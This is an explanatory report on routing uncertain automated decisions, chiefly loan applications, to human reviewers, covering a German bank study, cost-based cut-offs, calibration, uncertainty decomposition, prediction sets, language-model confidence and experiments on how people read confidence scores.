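# Human review of low-confidence automated decisions: what people prefer and how to route uncertain cases

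## How an uncertain automated decision reaches a human reviewer

In human review of low-confidence automated decisions, software decides the cases that look clear and passes the doubtful ones to a person, who decides them before the result goes out. Lenders use this process for loan applications, and Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, list fraud detection, medical triage and content moderation among the other fields where it applies. In the form they describe, the software gives every case a score between 0 and 1, and the operator sets two thresholds. Cases that score below the lower threshold automatically get one answer, and those above the upper threshold automatically get the opposite answer. Cases that score between the thresholds, in the review band, go to a reviewer.

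In lending, the score usually represents the default probability, which is the model's estimate of the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The applicant is the person the decision is about (research papers often say "decision subject"). A reviewer, such as a loan officer or risk analyst, examines cases that the model has not decided alone. A lender that automates every decision needs only one cut-off, the default probability above which it declines the application.

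### One application in a German bank

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a FAccT conference paper from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, reconstructs in detail how German institutions decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The researchers held a roundtable with 13 experts and then 13 interviews with 19 people. The fieldwork ran from May to September 2024, according to the page for HIIG's project *Human in the Loop?*. Ten interviewees worked for lending institutions, in posts ranging from management to auditing and IT. The other nine included debt counsellors, lawyers, financial researchers and staff of the credit bureau Schufa and the financial supervisor BaFin. The lender in the study is a composite of several institutions, so any single bank may work differently.

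When someone applies for a loan online or in a branch, the bank first checks its own records, such as income, spending and account history. It also obtains an outside credit score, usually from Schufa, which reflects missed payments, current loans and the number of credit cards, among other things. The bank's system uses this information to assess the applicant's creditworthiness and shows staff a traffic light, which is green to recommend approval, red to recommend refusal and yellow when there is no clear recommendation. If the light is yellow, the loan officer must bring in a risk analyst. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an English summary of the findings, describes the same step in terms of default risk. In its account, the bank approves or rejects an application at once if the risk falls within predefined ranges, and sends unclear cases to the analysts.

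Sources disagree about what kind of software controls the light. Experts told Züger and colleagues that it follows fixed if-then rules, which management sets and IT staff build into the system, and that it involves no machine learning. BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), which looked at German banks a little earlier, reported that automated lending decisions typically rest on logistic regression, a statistical method that learns from past loans how much weight to give each characteristic and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Part of the disagreement is probably about words, because BaFin defines machine learning very broadly. Both accounts can also be true of one bank, if a statistical score feeds into rules that assign the colours. Staff were also unsure. One customer adviser told the HIIG researchers that the system was probably AI, while managers insisted that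 it was rule-based.

### Who can change the outcome

The front-desk employee who meets the applicant has little power over the decision. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a longer German-language report from the same project, found that this employee has practically no discretion on a green or red light. On yellow, the employee may add a recommendation for the risk analyst, who is free to disregard it. Front-desk staff can look up the credit score, but it is not shown by default and few of them check it in practice. Much of their value comes earlier in the process, when they help applicants fill in the form correctly, because several interviewees named input errors as a reason applications fail.

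The risk analyst has far more discretion. According to the interviewees, analysts typically decide one or two cases a day. They see the automated rating along with everything else the bank holds or can obtain on the applicant. A credit risk expert told Züger and colleagues that people make the decisions, and that an analyst can approve a loan despite a poor rating if there are reasons that put the rating in perspective, or refuse one despite a good rating.

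That freedom has limits and drawbacks. Some interviewees thought that regulation narrows the analyst's discretion, and one thought that supervisors increasingly prefer automated processes. An analyst whose bonus depends on lending volume will probably take more risks than one whom the bank judges on accurate forecasts. Experience can also make analysts prejudiced. A business customer adviser described colleagues in the credit department who turned down a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in the same industry.

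Two other stories from the interviews show a gap in the traffic-light design. In one, a man had accepted a severance payment that would comfortably cover the ten months until his pension began, but the rating system had no field for this and recorded him as having no income. In the other, a colleague told the adviser to process a mortgage application from a couple on parental leave entirely by hand. An applicant with no recorded income is likely to get a red light, and applications with a red light do not go to an analyst. The man with the severance payment needed an employee to notice that the data was incomplete. Review of uncertain cases catches applications with middling scores but misses those that the system gets badly and confidently wrong, unless they reach a person some other way.

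Staff at the lender in the HIIG study can start a manual process, as they did for the couple. The bank will also look again at a red case if a front-desk employee flags it as exceptional or the customer expressly asks. Züger and colleagues consider the power to bypass the system important enough to propose a separate name for it, the "special case handling role".

Most interviewees considered human expertise central and superior, though some thought the system's recommendations more objective. They were describing their own work, and the study did not compare the analysts' decisions with what the software alone would have done. Züger and colleagues leave that comparison to future research and add that people are not always the better solution. Repayment records would allow only part of that comparison, since a bank learns whether a loan defaults only if it granted the loan.

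### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

"Human in the loop" and "human oversight" are loosely defined, and studies of what people think about them do not all test the same thing. Four arrangements need to be distinguished.

| Arrangement | When a person examines the case | Example from German lending |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Never | Some instalment loans, where BaFin found fully automated procedures |
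| Review of every case | Always, before the decision | Building loans, where staff check the data and the value of the property |
| Low-confidence review | Before the decision, and only if the model's confidence is low | The yellow light |
| Appeal review | After the decision, at the applicant's request | A second look at a red light because the customer asks for one |

An employee can take part in an automated decision without reviewing it. For example, a front-desk adviser may pass on an automated approval that he or she has no authority to question. The law may or may not count this as human involvement. Speed also doesn't show whether a person reviewed the case. BaFin found that banks offer some online building loans within minutes, but employees still verify the figures and the collateral. Larger corporate loans also require a second vote.

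Experiments on fairness often don't distinguish clearly between reviewing every case and reviewing only the doubtful ones. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) carefully separate the two in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Earlier researchers had told participants that a person supervised each of the algorithm's decisions. In the 2023 paper's loan scenario, a bank employee steps in only if the system's confidence is low. Both arrangements are called human oversight, but under the second, most applicants may never have their file read by a person.

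Software triggers a low-confidence review, sometimes without the applicant ever knowing, whereas an appeal depends on the applicant learning of the refusal, thinking it worth disputing and finding out how. In the conference poster *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023) call review before the decision "ex-ante" and review on appeal "ex-post", and point out that an appeal gives the applicant a second chance. Applicants who have already received a loan have no reason to appeal, so an appeal mostly offers something to gain. Review before the decision can help or hurt applicants, because reviewers will reject some people whom the software would have approved.

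An appeal does not always reach a person either. Yurrita and colleagues described two kinds of appeal to their participants. In one, the applicant objects and supplies new information, and the same system reassesses the application, so in the fully automated version of the scenario no person reviews the decision. In the other, a person who had no part in the first decision makes a new one from the information already on file. Only the second kind is certain to be appeal review as the table defines it. Some participants read about a bank with both low-confidence review and a right of appeal. The lender in the HIIG study also has both.

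### An invented lender

Real banks seldom publish what a good loan earns them or what a bad one costs, so a simple invented lender will serve for calculations. Each loan that the borrower repays earns it $500. Each default loses it $4,500. A refused application earns and costs nothing. If *p* is the default probability, the cut-off follows in two lines:

Expected profit from approving = (1 − *p*) × $500 − *p* × $4,500 = $500 − $5,000*p*

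This is above zero only if *p* < 500 ÷ 5,000 = 0.10, so the lender approves below 10%.

One default cancels the profit on nine repaid loans. A lender with these figures turns away an applicant who has an 85% chance of repaying, because such loans lose $250 each on average.

Credit researchers use more detailed versions of this calculation. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) makes the loss on a default proportional to the customer's credit line, so it varies between applicants. The cost of refusing someone who would have repaid is the lost profit, adjusted because the bank will lend the money to someone else. If that other customer is profitable on average, refusing costs less and the cut-off falls. The hypothetical lender ignores this adjustment and differences in loan size, so its cut-off stays at 10% for everyone.

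Suppose this lender sends applications with default probabilities from 8% to 12% to a reviewer. An applicant at 2% brings an expected profit of $400 and gets the loan automatically. An applicant at 30% would cost the lender $1,000 on average and is refused automatically. At 9.5%, the expected profit is $25, and a small error in the estimate would reverse the decision, so a person reviews the application. The 8% and 12% limits are illustrative, and a lender has to choose them carefully.

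For the applicant at 9.5%, the choice between approving and refusing is almost a tie, even though the model gives this person a 90.5% chance of repaying, which sounds like a confident prediction. What does a confidence score measure, then, and which kind of confidence should decide who gets a review?

Loan applicants may not want the review process that is most convenient for the lender. Some might prefer that a person read every file, some might settle for a right of appeal, and some might trust the software more than a loan officer who remembers a bad debt in their industry. Surveys and experiments are needed to learn what people want from human involvement and whether they consider human review of low-confidence decisions fairer than full automation.

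The benefit of human review depends on how accurate the reviewer is. Muric and Minton assume for their calculations that the reviewer is always right, which makes the gain large. At a default probability of exactly 10%, their invented lender earns nothing on average whether it approves or refuses. A reviewer who could identify every future defaulter would approve the other 90% of applications and earn the lender an average of $450 per application. A reviewer who tossed a coin would earn it nothing, before salary. Real reviewers presumably fall somewhere between the two, and they work on the cases that are hardest to decide from the available data.

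## What a confidence score measures in a loan decision

Researchers usually use a model's estimated probability of the more likely outcome as the confidence score. A loan with a 10% probability of default therefore scores 90%, because repayment is more likely, and so does a loan with a 90% probability of default. The score cannot fall below 50%, where both outcomes are equally likely. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) treat that point as maximum uncertainty and rescale the score to be zero there.

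A system can send every case with a confidence score below a set threshold to a human reviewer. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace this rule to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. This rule suits problems in which all errors are equally serious, which is rarely the case in lending.

### A 90% score on an evenly balanced decision

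The invented lender loses $500 in profit if it refuses someone who would have repaid, and it loses $4,500 if it approves someone who defaults. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected cost of each decision.

| Default probability | Usual confidence score | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of refusing | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | $90 | $490 | Approve, by $400 |
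| 10% | 90% | $450 | $450 | Neither |
| 30% | 70% | $1,350 | $350 | Refuse, by $1,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $2,250 | $250 | Refuse, by $2,000 |
| 90% | 90% | $4,050 | $50 | Refuse, by $4,000 |

When the probability of default is 10%, the model's confidence score for repayment is 90%, but approving and refusing the loan are equally good for the lender. The score is at its minimum when the probability of default is 50%, even though refusal is then clearly the right decision.

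Suppose the lender sends every application with a score below 80% to a reviewer. These applicants have default probabilities between 20% and 80%, and by the model's estimates the lender should refuse them all, because each loan would lose at least $500 on average. The close cases are applicants with default probabilities between 8% and 12%, but they score around 90% and get an automatic decision. Whenever the two errors cost different amounts, the gap in expected cost between approving and refusing is a better routing signal than the usual score, which sends the wrong cases to review. The gap shrinks to zero at the cut-off. How wide a band to review around the cut-off depends on what a review costs and how much it improves the decision.

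When one type of error is worse than the other, the cut-off moves away from 50% in any classification problem. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on reliable machine learning, works through a case where it drops to 25%. Researchers also use low cut-offs in credit models built on real data. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, used 1,345,310 loans from the US platform Lending Club and set the cut-off at 23%. An applicant exactly at that cut-off has a confidence score of 77% by the usual measure.

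### Borderline, thin-file and unfamiliar applicants

An automated decision may be doubtful because it is close to the cut-off, because the model has little relevant data about the applicant, or because the applicant differs from everyone in the training data. The usual confidence score can be high in the last two cases.

A borderline applicant might be a nurse with ten years of credit history who wants a loan that would strain her budget. The lender has granted thousands of similar loans and a tenth of them defaulted, so the model's estimate of a 10% default risk is solid, even though the lending decision is close. A reviewer with the same data can add little. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a person can outperform the best possible prediction from the recorded data only by using information the model lacks. For the nurse,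 that could be a signed contract for a better-paid job.

A thin-file applicant might be a 22-year-old with one credit card, opened five months ago. The model gives a default probability of 6% because people with such short histories default at about that rate, but this group includes both very safe and very risky borrowers. The invented lender sends only applications between 8% and 12% to a reviewer, so it approves this one automatically. A reviewer could have asked for bank statements or proof of rent payments, which might have moved the estimate to 2% or 20%.

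*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) measured the effect of such gaps in the US mortgage market, using credit reports on 50 million people linked to property and lender records. Credit scores were 7% to 9% worse at ranking future defaulters above other borrowers for minority or low-income applicants. Training a separate model for each group hardly narrowed the gap. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer past loans or shorter histories, explained roughly half of it. Additional records would therefore help these applicants more than better software would, and a reviewer is useful mainly for obtaining those records.

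An applicant can have a long credit history and still be unlike anyone in the model's training data, because lenders can train their models only on applicants they accepted. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who refuse applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt, even when the model's prediction is favourable. Such a lender has no repayment records for people with a judgment. If it drops the policy and the model gives one of them a default probability of 4%, that figure is an extrapolation from people without a judgment. A reviewer can find out what the debt was and whether the applicant has settled it. But the reviewer has no repayment records for such people either, so the lender might start with a small loan and see whether the applicant repays it.

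Kozodoi and colleagues also warn that lenders who test a model only on accepted applicants will overestimate its performance. They could check this because their data included loans that a lender had approved at random.

### Calibration

All these calculations assume that the probabilities are right. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: among applicants with a default probability of 8%, about 8% default, and so on along the scale. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst sorts past cases into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap between prediction and outcome in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

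ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |*p* − *d*|

The sum runs over the bins. For each bin, *n* is the number of loans, *p* is the average predicted default probability and *d* is the share of loans that defaulted. *N* is the total number of loans across all bins. Suppose the hypothetical lender tests its model by granting 1,000 loans without looking at the score.

| Predicted range | Loans | Average prediction | Defaults | Observed rate | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
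|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 500 | 3% | 20 | 4% | 1 point | 0.005 |
| 5–10% | 300 | 8% | 33 | 11% | 3 points | 0.009 |
| 10–20% | 200 | 14% | 24 | 12% | 2 points | 0.004 |
| Total | 1,000 | 6.7% | 77 | 7.7% | | 0.018 |

Although the ECE is only 0.018, the predicted and actual rates in the middle bin fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. The lender expects to earn an average of $100 on each of those 300 loans but loses an average of $50. The 2-point gap in the bottom bin doesn't cause this kind of loss, because the lender would normally refuse those applicants at either rate.

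The ECE also depends on how the analyst bins the loans. If all 1,000 loans go into one bin, the gaps partly cancel and the ECE falls to 0.010. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) describes this weakness, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues prefer the Brier score, which needs no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

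A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that a model is calibrated if it reports the overall rate for everyone. In the table's example, a model that gave all 1,000 applicants 7.7% would have an ECE of zero but could not distinguish one applicant from another.

The raw probabilities from Tiwari's model were far off, with an ECE of 0.2862 on loans from 2018. Training gave extra weight to defaults, the rarer outcome, which probably inflated the estimates. Tiwari then fitted a curve that converts raw probabilities into more realistic ones without changing how applicants ranked, and the ECE fell to 0.0585. The remaining error may partly reflect a change in the borrowers, since the default rate was 23.1% for loans from 2017 and 15.8% for those from 2018. The calibrated model's Brier score was 0.1273, only slightly better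 than the 0.1327 that would result from giving every applicant the 2018 default rate.

For one applicant in that study, calibration lowered the default probability from 90% to 61%. The recommendation stayed the same because both figures are far above the 23% cut-off. But under a rule that sends every case with a usual confidence score below 80% to a reviewer, this applicant would have been reviewed only with the calibrated score.

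Poor calibration can also mislead the reviewer directly. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit model had a calibration error of 0.1171, more than double its developers' limit of 0.05. It was overconfident at the low end of the scale, where most applications fall. The developers warn that the error carries over into the high, moderate or low risk band that the loan officer sees. Separately, people can misinterpret such numbers even when they are correct.

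### Calibrated overall, wrong for a subgroup

Suppose the invented lender's model assigns 1,000 applicants a 6% probability of default, and 60 of them would default. The model is perfectly calibrated at that score. But if 36 of the 800 applicants in one group would default, and 24 of the 200 in the other, the groups' true default rates are 4.5% and 12%. The lender approves all 1,000 automatically because 6% is outside its review band, and it loses an average of $100 on each loan to the smaller group.

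The reverse error hurts applicants. If the model gives a group a 15% probability of default when its true rate is 7%, the lender automatically refuses people who would have been profitable customers and never learns of the mistake. Low-confidence review misses both errors because it selects cases using the same inaccurate estimates.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found a similar pattern in 79,251 personal loans made by a large US online lender in 2019. The lender withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same applicant data, leaving out race and gender as US law requires of lenders. The substitute was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it markedly underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The lender's own score seems to have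 had the same faults, because among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The researchers had to infer race and gender from names and addresses, so the size of these differences is less certain than their direction.

A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group on a chosen list. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a scale from calibration across all applicants to calibration for each individual, which would mean perfect prediction from the available data. A lender can test only the groups it thinks to list, and its results for small groups are noisy. Dai and colleagues found that the estimated multicalibration error was above zero even when they tested the true probabilities on finite samples.

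Calibration error can be nearly as low for thin-file borrowers as for borrowers overall. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 for thin-file borrowers and 0.024 for everyone in the test data. The thin-file result is only limited reassurance, because the average error of 2.8 percentage points was larger than the share of thin-file borrowers in the class the model had to detect, which was 2.4%.

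A default by a borrower rated low-risk does not prove that the model was wrong. If 100 people each have a true default probability of 2%, about two will default, and it may be impossible to tell in advance which ones. A lender can find a bad estimate only by comparing predictions with outcomes for many similar borrowers, including some that it would not normally review.

### Uncertainty that a reviewer could reduce

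Two applicants with the same predicted default probability can differ in how much a review would help. Imagine 100 applicants whom the model puts at 10%. If each has a 10% chance of defaulting and nothing the reviewer could learn would change that, a review gains the lender nothing. Now imagine that the model still puts all 100 at 10%, but 50 have a 2% chance and the other 50 have an 18% chance. A reviewer who can tell them apart approves the safer half, earning an average of $400 per loan, and refuses the rest. The gain averages $200 per application, so a review that costs $40 is well worth it.

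Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, build a routing method on this difference. They divide a model's expected loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, into two parts. The irreducible loss would remain even if an ideal expert, or "oracle", gave the true probability for every case. The reducible loss is the rest, which consulting the oracle removes. Researchers often call the corresponding kinds of uncertainty aleatoric and epistemic. The system has three options:

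- Use the model's prediction, at a cost of irreducible loss + reducible loss.
- Consult the oracle, at a cost of irreducible loss + a consultation fee.
- Abstain, at a fixed penalty.

The irreducible loss is part of both of the first two options, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Consulting the oracle is better than using the model only if the reducible loss exceeds the fee. If the irreducible loss is high enough, abstaining is better than either. The usual confidence score measures total uncertainty, so routing by it wastes reviews on cases that the oracle can't predict well either.

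How much uncertainty is irreducible depends on the information available. Dai and colleagues simulated companies whose default risk they could calculate exactly, then hid facts such as the company's cash buffer. Hiding more facts increased the number of errors that even a perfect predictor would make. A loan reviewer can add information by requesting another document, but the software has to choose which cases to send for review before anyone has seen that document. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the software generally cannot find all the cases in which a person's extra information would help. At best, it can estimate how much reviewers help, on average, with applicants who look alike in the data.

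Peale and colleagues' method is hard to apply to loans as it stands. It requires a set of cases with several independent labels each, such as many people's descriptions of the same picture, but a loan has only one outcome. A lender could ask five analysts to assess each file, but that would measure how much the analysts disagree, not how likely the applicant is to default. The method also assumes an oracle that is never worse than the model, and a lender can't count on that from human reviewers.

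Splitting the loss clearly improved routing on artificial data. On three real datasets of images and sentence pairs, it added little once the researchers had calibrated the model, because cases with high total uncertainty also tended to have high irreducible uncertainty. It therefore makes sense for a lender to calibrate its model first.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) recommends almost the opposite of Peale and colleagues' routing rule. It advises collecting more training data when the model's uncertainty is high and the input is clear, and sending a case to a person when the input is ambiguous. Its examples are written reviews, which people can legitimately label differently, so human judgment helps settle what the answer should be. Whether a borrower repays is a matter of fact that a reviewer's opinion cannot settle, so Peale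 and colleagues' rule fits lending better. In lending, "abstain" might mean requesting more information, since the applicant still needs an answer.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible outcomes instead of a single probability. The lender chooses an error rate, say 5%. The software then calculates what share of known cases are at least as unusual as this one would be if the applicant repaid, and does the same for default. The set includes each outcome whose share is above 5%.

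If the shares are 30% for repayment and 2% for default, only repayment stays in the set and the software can decide. If they are 30% and 12%, both outcomes stay in the set and the software cannot rule out either. If they are 3% and 1%, the set is empty, which means that the applicant resembles neither the known repayers nor the known defaulters. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat the last two results as reasons not to predict. An empty set is especially useful because it can reveal an unfamiliar applicant who would pass as safe on the usual score.

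The method guarantees that, over many applicants, 95% of the sets contain the true outcome. This guarantee holds only if past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. Loan data often violate this condition because the past cases include only accepted applicants and default rates change from year to year.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to all the sets together, not to the automatic decisions alone. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets contain both outcomes and none is empty. Those 400 cannot be wrong, so all 50 expected errors fall among the 600 automatic decisions, an error rate of 8.3%. The guarantee also doesn't account for the cost of errors. If 5% of applicants default, a lender could meet the guarantee by predicting repayment for everyone.

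### Confidence from language models

A language model that reads a loan file does not automatically supply a reliable confidence score with its answer. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compares four ways to obtain one. The user can ask the model to state the probability that its answer is correct, or run the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. The other two ways use the probabilities the model assigns to words as it generates text. The user can combine the probabilities of the words or digits in the answer, or ask the model whether its answer is true and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". Commercial providers often withhold these probabilities, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, so many users have to rely on stated confidence or repeated runs.

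*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models' stated confidence was too high on average, more so on hard tasks, and too low on the easiest ones. A lender that sends only low-confidence decisions to human review may therefore miss hard cases and spend reviewers' time on easy ones.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability for every answer. Five of the models had worse Brier scores than a system that guesses at random and always states 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, slightly ahead of the one human participant at 0.105. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and gave nearly all its answers a probability either near 25% or above 80%. A threshold set anywhere between those clusters would select almost the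 same cases, so a lender could hardly adjust the number of reviews. The researchers stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is thin, since the most accurate model was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which tied for the best score to three decimal places.

Dai and colleagues' test is closer to lending. It includes short credit memos about simulated companies, which models use to estimate the chance of default within a year. One memo describes a healthcare business with strong cash flow, limited access to refinancing and three customers who provide 80.7% of its revenue. The researchers know its true default probability is 12.3% because they wrote the rules that generate the outcomes. They tested eight general language models and eight specialised "decision models", with 25 solved examples for each case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true credit-risk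 probabilities. The solved examples followed the same rules as the test cases, but a real lender's past loans may come from a different economy and a different group of borrowers than its new applicants.

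## How people interpret confidence scores

A reviewer can understand a confidence score and still distrust it, or trust it and rely on it when they shouldn't. Most experiments measure only one or two of understanding, trust and appropriate use. The participants are usually members of the public who guess incomes, solve puzzles or rate chatbot answers, although one experiment recruited people who work in lending.

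### What "85% confident" means to different people

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-up answers with confidence indicators such as "85%". All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figure meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

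Suppose a loan reviewer sees "will repay, 85% confident". A reviewer who reads the score as a frequency will expect about 15 in 100 such applicants to default, which is too many for this hypothetical lender. A reviewer who thinks the score means the system has already verified the application may skip the payslips. Eight interviews showed that people interpret scores in these ways, but not how common each interpretation is.

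In *Understanding Uncertainty*, Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied how lay decision-makers perceive and interpret uncertainty when an AI system helps them decide. Researchers have since run many experiments on displayed confidence, but they tend to measure trust or accuracy and seldom ask participants what they think the number means.

Professionals can find such displays confusing too. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes interviews with people who plan nurses' shifts, conducted as the planners used a prototype that displayed the uncertainty of its forecasts. Only five of 44 coded remarks about the display or its explanation were positive. One participant asked how the forecast uncertainty differed from the forecast itself. A note on how to read the chart did not clear up the confusion.

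Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 US chatbot users. Each saw one answer, right or wrong, to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, one of two other indicators, or no indicator. Trust was highest with labels and lowest with percentages, but the difference was small, and neither differed reliably from showing no indicator. The confidence level shown also had little effect. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62.

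Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator stopped affecting their trust. Those who had seen a high-confidence indicator lost more trust on average than those who had seen a low-confidence one. This fits the interviews, in which people called a confident wrong answer much worse than a hesitant right one. The experiment measured trust and perceived accuracy for a single answer that participants never had to act on. It didn't test whether they understood the indicator.

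### Following the score

Confidence has a much stronger effect on people who have to make a decision. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from a supposed AI, marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that 10 were right. Confidence matched correctness on eight puzzles (high when the suggestion was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on the other five.

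Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight well-matched puzzles and by 2 points on the seven reversed ones. High confidence led people to accept wrong suggestions, and low confidence led them to reject right ones. The first error is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. On the reversed puzzles, people who started with a wrong answer and then saw the right one kept their own more often than they switched.

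The 20 points probably overstate what a real score could achieve, because Fregosi and colleagues count confidence as calibrated only if it is high on right answers and low on wrong ones. Their calibrated score therefore separates the two perfectly. Under the ordinary definition, a calibrated model still gets one in ten of its 90%-confidence answers wrong.

People judging loan applications also agreed with the AI more often when its confidence score was high. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people with little lending experience to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. One group had no AI help. The other five saw a recommendation, its confidence score and the model's 83% accuracy in testing, and four of those groups also saw an explanation. The odds that participants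 agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high. Participants also rated these cases as easier.

In this experiment, following the higher scores was a bad strategy. The researchers included more errors than the AI usually made, to see whether people would rely on it too much. The AI was right on two of the four high-confidence applications and three of the four low-confidence ones. The eight practice cases had the same mix, but were too few to reveal such a pattern.

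Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed the decisions of 146 of these participants, along with those of 96 people who had screened job applicants. When the AI was right, a high confidence score nearly tripled the odds of a correct decision. The correct decision in those cases was always to agree with the AI, so this result is not separate evidence that the score improves judgment.

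The influence of a high score on reviewers is a particular problem for borderline loans. At our hypothetical lender, these loans score about 90% by the usual measure, and a reviewer who sees "90% confident" beside one may approve it without much thought. Showing the default probability next to the cut-off would be less misleading.

### When the person is unsure and the model is sure

People also weigh the model's confidence against their own. In *Why not both?* (2025), researchers in the United Kingdom asked 112 Americans to guess whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the model's prediction, and answered again. The 16 cases were split equally among the four combinations of high or low human confidence and high or low model confidence. One group saw only the prediction, and a second also saw its probability. A third saw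 both, plus how often the model correctly identified high and low earners, and a fourth saw all of this plus explanations.

Accuracy improved mainly when the person was unsure and the model was sure. This happened in three of the four groups, including the one that saw no probability, so showing the probability cannot have caused all of the gain. Presumably the model was better on those cases. There was some sign that the score helped, because only the three groups that saw a probability beat the model's 75% accuracy after advice. But two of those three had also done better than the other groups before any advice.

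When the model was unsure, its help produced a reliable gain in only one group, and only on cases where the participants were also unsure. The evidence that displaying a confidence score helps people therefore comes largely from cases where the model was confident, which a system that refers only low-confidence cases to people would never send them.

Participants said they relied on the model 13% less when they were confident themselves and 5% more when the model's confidence was high, so their own confidence had about three times as large an effect.

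### Scores that change the reviewer's own confidence

Reviewers' own confidence may depend on the scores they have seen. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%. Depending on the group, it acted as an adviser, an equal partner or a decision-maker that the participant only watched.

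Participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's average confidence while they worked with it, and some of the shift remained when they worked alone again. The shift occurred even among people who only watched, and immediate feedback on whether answers were correct weakened it. Accuracy stayed around 64%, so the shift made most participants more overconfident. In the first stage, the more accurate participants had been slightly more confident than the others, but this link disappeared once the AI was introduced.

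All the groups worked with an AI in the middle stage, so people's confidence might have drifted somewhat without it. But overly confident people became less confident, moving towards the AI's level, while less confident people became more confident, so a general boost from practice is unlikely to explain the change.

Overconfident people are less likely to accept an AI's advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each extra point of confidence, measured before people saw the AI's prediction, cut their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Li and colleagues found that, among participants who had the AI as an adviser, those with poorly calibrated confidence more often rejected its correct advice. A displayed score could therefore make reviewers more confident in their own judgment and less willing to accept the model's advice.

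Loan reviewers rarely get the quick feedback that weakened the effect, since a default may come months or years after the decision. Reviewers who see mainly low scores might also be affected in the opposite direction and lose confidence in sound judgments, but Li and colleagues tested only an AI whose confidence averaged 80%.

### Why less detail can help a loan specialist

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose in *Calibrated Coarsening* that loan specialists may decide better if they see less of the AI's output. Coarsening means replacing an exact score with a few categories. "Calibrated" here means that the designer calculates where to set the boundary between categories. It doesn't mean that the probabilities match observed frequencies. The score is the estimated probability of repayment, so a high score favours the applicant.

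A specialist might give the AI too little weight. For example, she might dislike an applicant's short employment history and approve only if the AI's estimated chance of repayment is above 65%. But that estimate already accounts for the employment history, and the right rule in this case is to approve above 50%. If she sees exact scores, she will wrongly refuse such applicants whenever the score is between 50% and 65%.

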